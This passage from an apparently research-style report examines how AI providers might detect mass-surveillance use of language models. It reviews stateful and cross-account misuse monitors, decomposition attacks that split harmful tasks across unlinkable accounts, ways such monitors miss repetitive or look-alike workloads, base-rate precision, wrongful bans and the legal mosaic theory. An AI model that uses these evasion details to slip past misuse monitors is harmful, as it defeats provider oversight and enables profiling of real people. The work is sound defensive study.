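| Highly repetitive prompts | Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt | Present, but also in most ordinary batch work |
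| Volume concentrated in a few areas | Reasoning, coding and the use of tools | Concentrated on people, as in market research |
| Content suited to the purpose | Requests for written-out reasoning | Fields for politics or religion, which pollsters also use |

The first two signals are the strongest, and they detect an attempt to hide. They can help even when each conversation looks ordinary. In a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic reported on, Claude played invented people in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", because the instructions looked like those of any companion app. But most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks based in China, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often stop accounts like these.

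These methods would not expose a surveillance company in a supported country that opens one account in its own name and pays with its own card. In Liu's graph, the company would be a single node with no suspicious edges, and an identity check would show a registered business. The provider would have to compare the requests themselves to recognize that together they amount to surveillance.

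## How well do monitors that look across many requests work?

Researchers have built several monitors that compare requests with one another. Monitors that can read the whole task perform best in tests. But the tests mostly use hacking exercises and dangerous questions about chemistry or biology, so the results may not carry over to surveillance.

### How a stateful monitor works

The designer of a monitor first chooses its unit, the group of calls it evaluates together. This can be one conversation, one account or a group of linked accounts. A unit that is too small contains only part of the job. A single conversation is therefore a poor unit for detecting bulk profiling, because each batch of 25 posts is usually a separate conversation. A unit that is too large mixes unrelated customers, and several innocent jobs can look like one bad one.

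The monitor then reduces each call to something small enough to store and compare, such as a suspicion score, a one-sentence summary or an embedding. Next it groups related calls. It can use the API key to group calls within an account, but to group them across accounts it has to rely on similar content or the kind of links that payment companies use against fraud.

Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that does this while the customer waits for an answer. It handles each new request in four steps:

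1. A language model reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with the centre of each existing cluster. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
3. The monitor stores the request in its cluster, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by score.
4. The monitor adds up the highest few scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they form an attack.

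Suppose the monitor adds up the top five scores and the threshold is 2. Five requests that each score 0.45, sent from five accounts, would total 2.25 and trigger a review, although none looks very suspicious alone. A single request with a high score can also trigger a review.

Comparing requests with cluster centres keeps the process fast. If a million stored requests form 5,000 clusters, a new request needs 5,000 comparisons rather than a million. The final review is slower, but it was rare enough that about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. In the tests, the same model (GPT-4.1 mini) did both the first scoring and the final review, so the improvement came from giving it more evidence. A provider could instead use a stronger model or a person for the final review.

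A human reviewer needs a description of the cluster rather than thousands of prompts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) includes a prompt for generating a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words with a model. The model must be specific and "assume neither good nor bad faith". A cluster of profiling calls might get the name "Infer the location and politics of social media users", which is more informative than any one batch of posts. Summaries also limit how much customer text the reviewer reads.

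### Monitors that read one conversation or one account

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called TurnGate to read a whole conversation and the answer the main model is about to give. TurnGate decides whether that answer would complete what the user needs for a harmful goal.

On new conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, TurnGate failed to stop 17.7% of the harmful ones in time. It also blocked 16.6% of innocent conversations on similar topics. In 40.9% of the harmful conversations, it stepped in too early, before the answer that mattered.

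Other monitors did worse on the same conversations. An earlier design, the sequential monitor, reads only the user's queries. Using GPT-5.2, it missed 41.2% of the harmful conversations and blocked 35.2% of the innocent ones. Llama Guard 3, a standard content filter, received the full conversation and the proposed answer but let through 99.8% of each kind. A monitor with access to the whole task therefore also has to look for harm that builds up across requests.

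TurnGate was much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. Surveillance resembles neither subject, so a monitor trained on either would probably do poorly on it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. Each monitor could read one agent's record but not records from other accounts. In one part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests.

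The researchers measured performance partly by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful record a higher score than a random innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the split-up tasks, a monitor that read everything so far reached 0.96, and it caught 95.6% of harmful records when allowed to flag up to 10% of innocent ones.

A monitor that read only the agent's current message still reached 0.90, so many individual steps in this test must have looked suspicious on their own, unlike a typical profiling call.

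The monitors were worse at flagging harm at the right time. The benchmark gives credit only if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The best monitor did this in about half of the harmful records, and most mistimed flags came too early. Monitors also wrongly flagged many records in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even the monitors that focused on the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these.

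An account's history gives a monitor more evidence than a single conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumed that the provider could link all of a user's queries, even across separate sessions. The monitor kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, and a language model read them together to judge the user. For Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 without this stored history to 0.86 with it. For a smaller model trained to detect the specific attacks being tested, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

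The questions in that study were about biology and cybersecurity. The innocent users' prompts came from questions that models normally answer on the same subjects, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

### Monitors that read traffic from many accounts

To test their cross-account monitor, Brown and colleagues split hacking exercises among several accounts and mixed them with innocent conversations. They compared it with a stateless monitor that used the same model:

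| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Stateless, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor is better, but it still refuses many innocent conversations. The researchers used 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 innocent ones. Refusing 1.47% of the innocent ones means about 400 wrong refusals, more than the total number of harmful conversations.

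Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor to help the researchers improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, because the testers reused variants of the same prompts across sessions and accounts. Its flagging rate rose as related activity accumulated across sessions. This is encouraging for surveillance detection, since a profiling job reuses its instructions far more often than the testers did. An early version had too many false alarms because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long.

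*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads every request but has no information about who sent it. Its main component is a small model trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even if they share few words. When a new request arrives, a second model first checks whether it nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate reuses its earlier decision. Otherwise, TwinGate blocks the request if the main model places it close enough to an earlier one.

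TwinGate's dataset contains 3.62 million requests, covering about 8,700 harmful and 250,000 innocent split-up tasks, as well as about 600,000 unrelated requests. The same models split both kinds of task so that TwinGate couldn't recognize the harmful ones by the style of the splitting. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful ones while blocking fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests.

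Long jobs would strain TwinGate's memory. One graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million past requests, or about an hour of traffic at the 1,700 requests a second that the system could process. The million-person profiling job priced earlier runs for 30 days. TwinGate still worked well when it could store only a quarter of the traffic, but a quarter of 30 days' traffic at that rate is about 1.1 billion requests, far more than one card held.

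TwinGate did much worse in a harder test that Sun, Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They used 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code, and set each monitor to block no more than 1% of the innocent requests and 0.5% of other traffic. At those settings, TwinGate and an adapted version of Brown's monitor stopped none of the harmful tasks. They argue that without a reliable way to link requests, no monitor can combine strong protection with few false blocks.

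Most of the innocent requests in the original TwinGate test concerned unrelated subjects, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the harmful ones. The August test is closer to the surveillance problem, where a pollster and a security bureau may want the same form filled in.

### Why these tests don't cover surveillance

None of these benchmarks includes a surveillance workload. Brown and colleagues mention surveillance for authoritarian governments as a form of misuse, but they tested only hacking tasks.

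Researchers choose harmful tasks in a way that would probably exclude surveillance. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues kept only questions that a safety-trained model refused, and Sun and colleagues kept only tasks that two models refused when asked to do them in full. Anthropic reported no refusals in the S2T case, in which Claude sorted social media users by politics and location, so a benchmark limited to tasks that models refuse might have excluded this case.

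The harmful tasks also have a forbidden end product, such as a working attack, and each consists of a few different steps. If the monitor blocks a necessary step, the attacker may be unable to finish. Surveillance repeats one operation over many people and has no final answer to block, so stopping one call barely affects the resulting register of people.

Brown's cross-account test and the TwinGate test both count a harmful task as caught if the monitor blocks any of its requests. A monitor that wrongly blocks 0.2% of innocent requests would block about 2,000 calls in a permitted job of a million calls, if its errors were spread evenly. By this standard, almost every job of that size would count as caught, whether or not it was surveillance.

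The monitors also make little use of request volume. Brown's monitor adds up only the highest few scores in a cluster, so a million calls that each score 0.02 look no more suspicious than ten. TwinGate allows a request that closely repeats one it has already allowed. That makes sense for most traffic, but it could let a profiling job's calls through because they are repetitive.

### What a surveillance monitor could measure

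A surveillance monitor would need to measure the workload as a whole instead of looking for suspicious calls. None of the studies above tested the design proposed here. For each call, a model would fill in a short record of whom the text describes, what the customer wants to know about them and where the information seems to come from. The monitor would combine these records into five measures.

The monitor would count the distinct real people a workload describes, leaving out fictional characters, products and companies. It can do this without a list of names. A program can turn each name or account handle into a hash, a random-looking string of bits that is always the same for the same input, so repeated names don't raise the count. About one hash in 1,024 starts with ten zeros, so if the longest run of leading zeros is ten, the workload has probably covered roughly a thousand people.

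The standard version of this method, HyperLogLog, combines many such counters to reduce the error. With 16,384 counters, it uses about 12 kilobytes of memory and is typically accurate to within 1%. A provider could therefore keep a running total long after deleting the prompts. The method counts identifiers, though, so one person with three handles would count as three people.

The monitor would record how many people the customer wants to classify by sensitive attributes (politics, religion, health, ethnicity, sexuality or immigration status). It could also record requests to identify exploitable weaknesses.

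The monitor would check whether the instructions stay the same while the posts or records change. Most batch work also reuses its instructions, so this check mainly helps to decide which calls belong to the same workload.

The monitor would check whether the customer combines different kinds of information about the same person, such as posts and phone records. Each added source makes a file on an individual more useful, whereas a study of public opinion can often use a single source.

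**Persistence.** The monitor would estimate how many people reappear later. HyperLogLog can do this too, because the counts for two periods can be merged to estimate how many people appear in either. If a workload covers 60,000 people in one month and 60,000 in the next, but only 70,000 across both, about 50,000 people appear in both months. Repeated coverage suggests that the customer is following people rather than doing a one-off analysis.

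The table gives invented values for six workloads to show how the measures might work together. It leaves out reuse of one form, which would be close to 100% for all six.

| Workload | People | Sensitive attributes | Sources joined | People who reappear the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of residents' politics | 1,000,000 | Politics, religion | Posts and phone records | 80% |
| Opinion research | 50,000 | Politics | None | 5% |
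| Retailer merging customer lists | 1,000,000 | None | Two customer lists | 10% |
| Bank screening its clients | 1,000,000 | None | Accounts and sanctions lists | 95% |
| Hospital group summarising records | 200,000 | Health | Records from several clinics | 60% |
| Government news briefings | 200 | Politics | None | 50% |

No single column separates surveillance from the other workloads. Suppose the monitor sends a workload to a reviewer if it covers more than 10,000 people, asks for a sensitive attribute, and either joins sources or has at least half of its people reappear. This rule would flag the register but not the pollster, the retailer or the bank. It would also flag the hospital group, although a reviewer could probably clear that case quickly by checking who the customer is.

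The rule would miss the news briefings, which cover too few people. Lowering the threshold to 100 people would catch them, but it would also flag many small research projects and newsrooms. The rule would also miss software projects like Lakana 360, the Malian phone-monitoring platform. Catching those would require a separate check for code and specifications that describe interception or dossiers.

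### How to test it

The test set should contain whole workloads, each with thousands of calls. The surveillance examples should cover matching, profiling, triage and combinations of these. They should use invented people, since profiling real people without consent would do some of the harm the monitor is supposed to prevent. Some prompts should state a surveillance purpose and others should be neutral, to test how much the monitor depends on operators stating their purpose.

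The innocent examples should mostly be tasks that resemble surveillance: customer-record merging, bank screening, opinion research, epidemiology, content moderation and legal document review. Each should be paired with a surveillance example of similar size and form. Sun and colleagues recommend including innocent requests for the same capability as the harmful ones, because otherwise a monitor can score well by blocking that capability for everyone.

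Some pairs should contain identical sets of calls, one from a political scientist and the other from a security bureau. A monitor that reads only the calls can't tell them apart, so it will flag both or neither. These pairs would show how often a reviewer needs information from outside the calls.

Attack examples and innocent look-alikes should be generated the same way. In the August study, every innocent look-alike began with the same 162 characters, left over from how the researchers had produced it. A simple word-based classifier could tell the look-alikes from the attackers' requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. After the researchers deleted the shared text, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.49, about the same as guessing.

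The researchers should score each workload once, however many calls it contains. They should report the share of innocent workloads flagged, the share of surveillance workloads caught, and the number of people the operator had profiled before the first flag. That last figure matters because a monitor that flags a register of 50,000 people prevents far more harm than one that flags it only after it has grown to five million. To test the monitor on unfamiliar jobs, they could leave one type of workload out of training, as Shen and colleagues did with chemistry and cybersecurity.

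Estimating a monitor's false positive rate reliably requires many innocent workloads. If a monitor flags none of 3,000, we can be about 95% confident that its true false positive rate on similar workloads is below 0.1%. At 10,000 calls per workload, the set would contain 30 million calls, and generating the answers would cost about $10,500 at the batch rate used earlier. A provider or a well-funded university group should be able to afford that.

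Outside researchers would still have to guess how real banks, pollsters and hospitals write their prompts. A provider could run the monitor on its customers' requests without acting on the flags and have reviewers check a sample. Since nearly all customers are presumably innocent, the share flagged would be a good estimate of the false positive rate in real use.

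## How many innocent customers would be flagged, and what should follow a flag?

Suppose a provider has one million customers, 50 of whom run surveillance. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everybody else. It will flag 45 surveillance operators and about 5,000 innocent customers, so its precision, the share of flagged customers who run surveillance, is about 0.9%. Most bank alerts are also false, but their precision is higher, at roughly 5% to 10%.

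These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many surveillance operators are among a large provider's customers. The calculation is still useful because it shows that precision depends much more on some inputs than on others.

### What precision depends on

Let b be the base rate, d the share of surveillance operators that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. Then:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

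The top of the fraction is the share of all customers who are correctly flagged, and the bottom is the share who are flagged at all. In the example, b is 0.00005, d is 0.9 and f is 0.005. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 5,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector catches all 50 operators | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| Detector catches half of them | 25 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
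| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 500 customers run surveillance | 450 | 5,000 | 8.3% |
| Five customers run surveillance | 4.5 | 5,000 | 0.09% |

Cutting false positives greatly raises the share of flagged customers who are actually operators, while catching every operator barely changes it. For that share to reach 90%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 200,000. To demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence, a provider would have to run the detector on about 600,000 innocent workloads without a single false flag.

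Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same thing for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If the software caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 innocent entries, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would have stopped responding to alarms at that false alarm rate.

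The usual ways of scoring detectors can hide this problem. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks. At the 10% false positive limit used in their benchmark, a provider with a million innocent customers would flag 100,000 of them. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of models that look for disloyal employees, two models had the same combined score (an F1 of 0.80), but one had a false positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41.

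It helps to report precision at several assumed base rates, as *SITO* (2026) does for a commercial filter that looks for harmful text, but its lowest rate, 1%, is 200 times the rate in the example here. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that a defence that lets 99.9% of innocent interactions pass would have a precision of 47.4% if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack. At the base rate assumed here, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of only 4.3%.

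*Evaluating Deception* also suggests checking only high-value decision points, which raises the base rate among the cases checked. A provider could run its detector only on customers who profile more than 10,000 people. If 20,000 customers do, including 40 of the 50 operators, and the error rates stay the same, the detector would flag 36 operators and about 100 innocent customers, a precision of 26%. But the false positive rate would probably rise, because this filter removes bakeries and software firms and keeps pollsters and banks, which are much easier to mistake for surveillance operators.

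### How far volume can help

In the earlier estimate, profiling a million people took two million calls. It seems that this much traffic should expose the operator, and a good mathematical argument supports this.

For each call, a monitor can estimate how likely the call would be if the customer were running surveillance, and how likely if the customer were an ordinary business. It divides the first probability by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then takes the natural logarithm. The result is a quantity of evidence measured in nats. It works like the match weight used to compare records, which takes logarithms to base 2 instead. If the calls are independent, the monitor can add up their evidence:

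odds of surveillance after n calls = starting odds × e^(sum of the n log-likelihood ratios)

Suppose a surveillance operator's calls give 0.02 nats of evidence each on average, so a typical call is only 2% more likely to come from a surveillance operator than from an ordinary business. No reviewer would notice a difference that small in a single call. But after 1,000 calls the total is 20 nats, which multiplies the odds of surveillance by e^20, or about 485 million. The starting odds were 50 to 999,950, or about 1 to 20,000, so they are now about 24,000 to 1. The odds pass 1 to 1 after roughly 500 calls, which the million-person job would reach in 11 minutes.

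The statistician Abraham Wald turned this kind of running total into a formal test in 1945, and researchers now use versions of it to check AI systems. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the auditor raises an alarm when the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 1/α. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α, however long the test runs. For the target of one false flag in 200,000 customers, the threshold would be 12.2 nats, or about 610 calls at 0.02 nats each. In theory, a quarter of an hour would therefore provide enough calls to overcome the base-rate problem.

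### Why it fails against look-alikes

The calculation depends on each query providing independent evidence about the customer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), which multiplies likelihood ratios across queries to audit AI providers, assumes that the model's answers are independent of one another once the queries are known. Queries in a profiling workload are not independent, because the customer writes the instructions once and a program pastes them into every call. If a form with a field for politics is slightly suspicious, repeating it a thousand times adds no further evidence about the customer.

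Survey researchers have a similar problem when they question a thousand pupils from one school instead of a thousand from all over the country. Their correction for it also gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is lost here. If the evidence from any two calls in a workload has a correlation of ρ, then n calls are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.05, 1,000 calls are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and so are a million. The evidence from 20 independent calls comes to 0.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5 instead of 485 million.

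A monitor that doesn't account for this will make confident mistakes about large customers. Suppose a polling company's form looks slightly more like surveillance than ordinary traffic does, by the same 0.02 nats per call. After 1,000 calls, the monitor will calculate odds of 24,000 to 1 that the company runs surveillance, and each further call will raise those odds.

The comparison group matters just as much. The 0.02 nats came from comparing surveillance with ordinary business, most of which has nothing to do with profiling people. The useful comparison is between surveillance and the look-alike. When a political scientist and a security bureau send the same posts and the same form, each call is equally likely from either of them. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so even a million such calls provide no evidence about which of the two sent them.

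Suppose 5,000 of the million customers profile large numbers of people for permitted reasons. With enough calls to analyze, a monitor could rule out nearly all the other innocent customers. That would leave those 5,000 and the 50 surveillance operators, so the monitor's precision would be about 1%, hardly better than the original detector's 0.9%. Analyzing more calls would strengthen the evidence that all 5,050 customers are profiling people, but it wouldn't show why they are doing it.

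A monitor can also miss surveillance because it was designed to detect the wrong pattern. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative hypothesis can leave a running test powerless even when something is wrong. A monitor modelled on the published cases, with their ministry templates, could similarly miss surveillance that uses a plainly worded form.

Long workloads do offer one advantage, because people make slips. For example, one user's remark about being an information security officer for the Chinese state can be more useful than any number of forms. But this only helps when a person is typing, since a program that sends the same text two million times doesn't make such slips.

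### What evidence from outside the calls adds

A provider can distinguish surveillance from its look-alikes using facts about who the customer is, where the data came from and who receives the results. Suppose the provider learns who each of the 5,050 customers works for, and finds that 20 of the 50 surveillance operators and five of the 5,000 look-alikes have a security agency as a client. Among customers with such a client, 20 out of 25 run surveillance, so precision rises from 1% to 80%. Having such a client provides about 6 nats of evidence, as much as 300 independent calls at 0.02 nats each, though in this example the calls don't help distinguish the two groups.

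Evidence that clears people is less decisive. Suppose 4,000 of the look-alikes can prove what their work is for, with an ethics approval or a banking licence, and five of the operators fake such proof. Accepting the proof is well worth doing because it spares 4,000 innocent customers further trouble. But only 45 of the remaining 1,045 customers, or 4.3%, run surveillance, so most people who can't provide proof are still innocent.

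In practice, identical work can serve different purposes. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who used the same template, word for word, to disguise both political messages and shop promotions as posts by ordinary people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example from hacking. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to break into it. OpenAI responded with a scheme that gives more capable or permissive models to people who pass identity and trust checks.

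Microsoft had to rely almost entirely on outside evidence in 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using its cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that Microsoft had promised not to look at the customer's content, so it examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the report, including details of how much storage Israel's defense ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

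Outside evidence can also be misleading. A surveillance company can present a real contract with a marketing firm and leave out its other clients. Tips can be malicious, and if an AI provider gave complaints a lot of weight, the targets of a mass complaint campaign like the one planned against Uyghur journalists could lose access.

### Who would be flagged by mistake

Some innocent customers could face a much higher risk of a false flag than the average of 0.5%. If the detector flagged 40% of the 5,000 look-alikes, such as polling companies, and 0.3% of everyone else, such as bakeries, the average would still be 0.5%.

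Real classifiers are uneven in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for dangerous requests. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written for experts. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so some of this gap may close. It would be harder to close for surveillance, because even a classifier that fully understands a query can't find its purpose in the text if it isn't there.

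Errors can also cluster around features unrelated to what a detector is looking for. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text that were set to wrongly flag 1% of human writing in a benchmark. On real web pages from before such text was common, one detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The mistakes were concentrated on particular websites, apparently because the detector was reacting to page templates. A surveillance detector might similarly flag everyone who uses a popular data-extraction template, or make more mistakes on newsrooms that work in two languages.

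Journalists, researchers and human rights groups are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged because they study the same people and subjects as security services. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* documents a phishing campaign against journalists who report on how the Chinese Communist Party pursues its critics abroad. Investigating such a campaign involves collecting suspicious messages and accounts, connecting them and keeping notes on the people targeted. If the reporters who found the S2T brochure had used a model to search the leaked military files, their prompts would probably have been full of other people's names and private documents.

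Some wrongly flagged customers will have had their API keys stolen. In one hacking case from the same threat report, a criminal used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a surveillance operator used a stolen key, the provider would correctly identify the surveillance but wrongly suspect the key's owner.

### Choosing a response

At a precision of 0.9%, the provider flags 111 innocent customers for every surveillance operator. A response at that stage makes sense only if it prevents more harm from the one operator than it causes to the 111 innocent customers. When outside evidence raises precision to 80%, there is one innocent customer for every four operators, and much harsher measures become reasonable.

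| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | Effect on a surveillance operator |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A stranger reads some of the customer's prompts | None until the reviewer decides |
| Asking what the work is for | A few minutes, and perhaps an awkward disclosure | A warning, and an opportunity to lie |
| Requiring documents | Days or weeks, and some can't comply | Has to forge them or use somebody else's |
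| Slowing the service | Large jobs finish late | The register grows more slowly |
| Suspension during review | The customer's product may stop working for its own users | The register stops growing, at least with this provider |
| Ban | Permanent loss of the service | Has to open new accounts or use another model |

Human review is feasible at this scale. If reviewing each of the 5,045 flagged customers took half an hour, the work would take about 2,500 hours, somewhat more than a year for one person. If the detector produced that many new flags every month, the provider would need about 16 reviewers. The reviewers would need access to information beyond the prompts, however, or they would be unable to resolve the same cases the monitor couldn't.

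Delay also does harm, because the million-person job adds about 33,000 people a day to the register. If the provider spent a week questioning the customer while the account ran at full speed, the job would add more than 230,000 people. Slowing the account to a tenth of its usual speed would reduce that to about 23,000. Slowing suits this problem quite well because a batch customer often has nobody waiting for each answer. It would be much worse for a hospital with a chatbot, and it would do little to hinder a system that briefs a ministry on 30 articles a day.

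*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an earlier analysis of the same dilemma in computer security, notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For surveillance, though, waiting helps only if the provider uses the time to learn something new, because another week of queries in the same form won't settle whether the flag was right.

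The companies' written rules already allow graded responses. Under *Abuse monitoring*, Google first emails the customer to understand what they are doing, then moves to temporary limits and temporary suspension, and closes the account only as a last resort. Anthropic can warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate, and under its policy, running into an automatic block does not by itself indicate a violation.

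According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to certain models when suspected hacking activity passes a threshold, and it accepts that this will occasionally affect legitimate security work. If a business labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI can cut off one user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

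That distinction would matter for surveillance too. If one client of a data-analysis company profiles dissidents, a provider that can tell the clients apart doesn't have to shut out the rest. To allow this, the company has to give the provider a way to follow each client's activity.

Verifying customers in advance would spare many of them a suspension, but it also burdens them. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's coding tools, lists complaints of weeks-long waits and one case in which false positives blocked verification itself. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had verified at once reports passing the identity check but still being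 turned down by OpenAI, whose support team had no way to escalate the case.

These individual complaints show what a small newsroom might face if it had to pass verification before analysing a leak, but not how often verification fails. Anthropic's policy names two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and neither is meant for users who study large numbers of people.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

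Anthropic's account bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), to 1.45 million in the second half. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

Successful appeals rose even faster. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the next six months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000, or nearly 11%.

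The figures cover bans for every reason, including accounts opened from unsupported countries, and don't separate out bans for surveillance. They are also a poor measure of mistakes. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in that half-year, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many of those who didn't appeal were probably spammers or resellers who knew why they had lost access. Some may have been innocent people who gave up, and we can't tell the two groups apart from the published numbers.

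Banned users must log in and fill out a form to appeal, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says replies are taking longer than normal. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review, and users banned for breaking the usage policy can usually still export at least some of their data. For API customers, warnings depend on thresholds of violating activity across the whole account, so a company could receive a warning because of a single department or client.

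Social media companies' greater experience with automated bans is not reassuring. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said no further review was possible.

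Meta disabled the accounts of a Juneteenth community group in New York over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over the accounts. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group, sent identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but Meta restored the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

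Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools caused the five bans the newspaper raised. That may well be true, but a lower error rate doesn't help someone who has been banned by mistake and can't reach anyone able to correct it.

Wrongly suspending one API customer can also cut off many other people who rely on its service. In May 2026, a developer posting as sanjay_kinta (2026) reported in *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)* that an automated Google suspension had shut down a financial app. The suspension was triggered by how the app's Gemini API key was set up, not by anything its users had asked the model. The developer had deleted the key but was still waiting for an appeal.

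An appeal by a customer suspected of surveillance would be useful only if the reviewer could consider facts the detector didn't have. A reviewer who only rereads the prompts will see the same million forms and probably reach the same conclusion. A newsroom could offer its past publications, or have a press association vouch for it, without describing the investigation or naming a source. The provider would then have to decide which associations to trust, and in some countries the government controls them.

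## What can intelligence oversight law teach about judging queries in aggregate?

Police and intelligence agencies also collect information in small pieces, and courts and auditors have spent years deciding when collecting many pieces requires permission. The resulting rules apply to governments, not AI providers, but they address the same problem. The FBI's experience shows how rules for large numbers of queries work and how they fail.

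### When watching becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search someone. Seeing a car go by on a public road doesn't count as a search, since anyone could have seen it. Judges traditionally decided whether each step of an investigation was a search on its own, much as a stateless monitor evaluates each call separately.

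In United States v. Maynard (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington held that tracking Antoine Jones's car by GPS for four weeks was a search, although every trip took place in public. The judges reasoned that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little, but the same visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby shop reveals a good deal. Under this reasoning, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, a series of observations can be a search even when no single observation is one.

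Four weeks of car trips show habits that no single trip can. Judge David Sentelle nevertheless argued that combining trips makes no difference to privacy. The expectation of privacy on a highway is zero, he wrote in a passage that Lawfare quotes, and "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." That reasoning holds only if the trips reveal no more together than they do separately. A provider that adds up single-call violations makes the same mistake, and would find zero violations even if the calls together built a register of 25 million people.

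The Supreme Court took up the same case as United States v. Jones (2012). It agreed that the police had carried out a search, but the majority based this on their having physically attached a device to the car. As *A Shattered Looking Glass* explains, five justices joined separate opinions sympathetic to some version of the mosaic theory. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought the tracking had become a search before the fourth week but didn't say when.

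In Carpenter v. United States (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that even seven days of records required a warrant, and left open whether a shorter period would.

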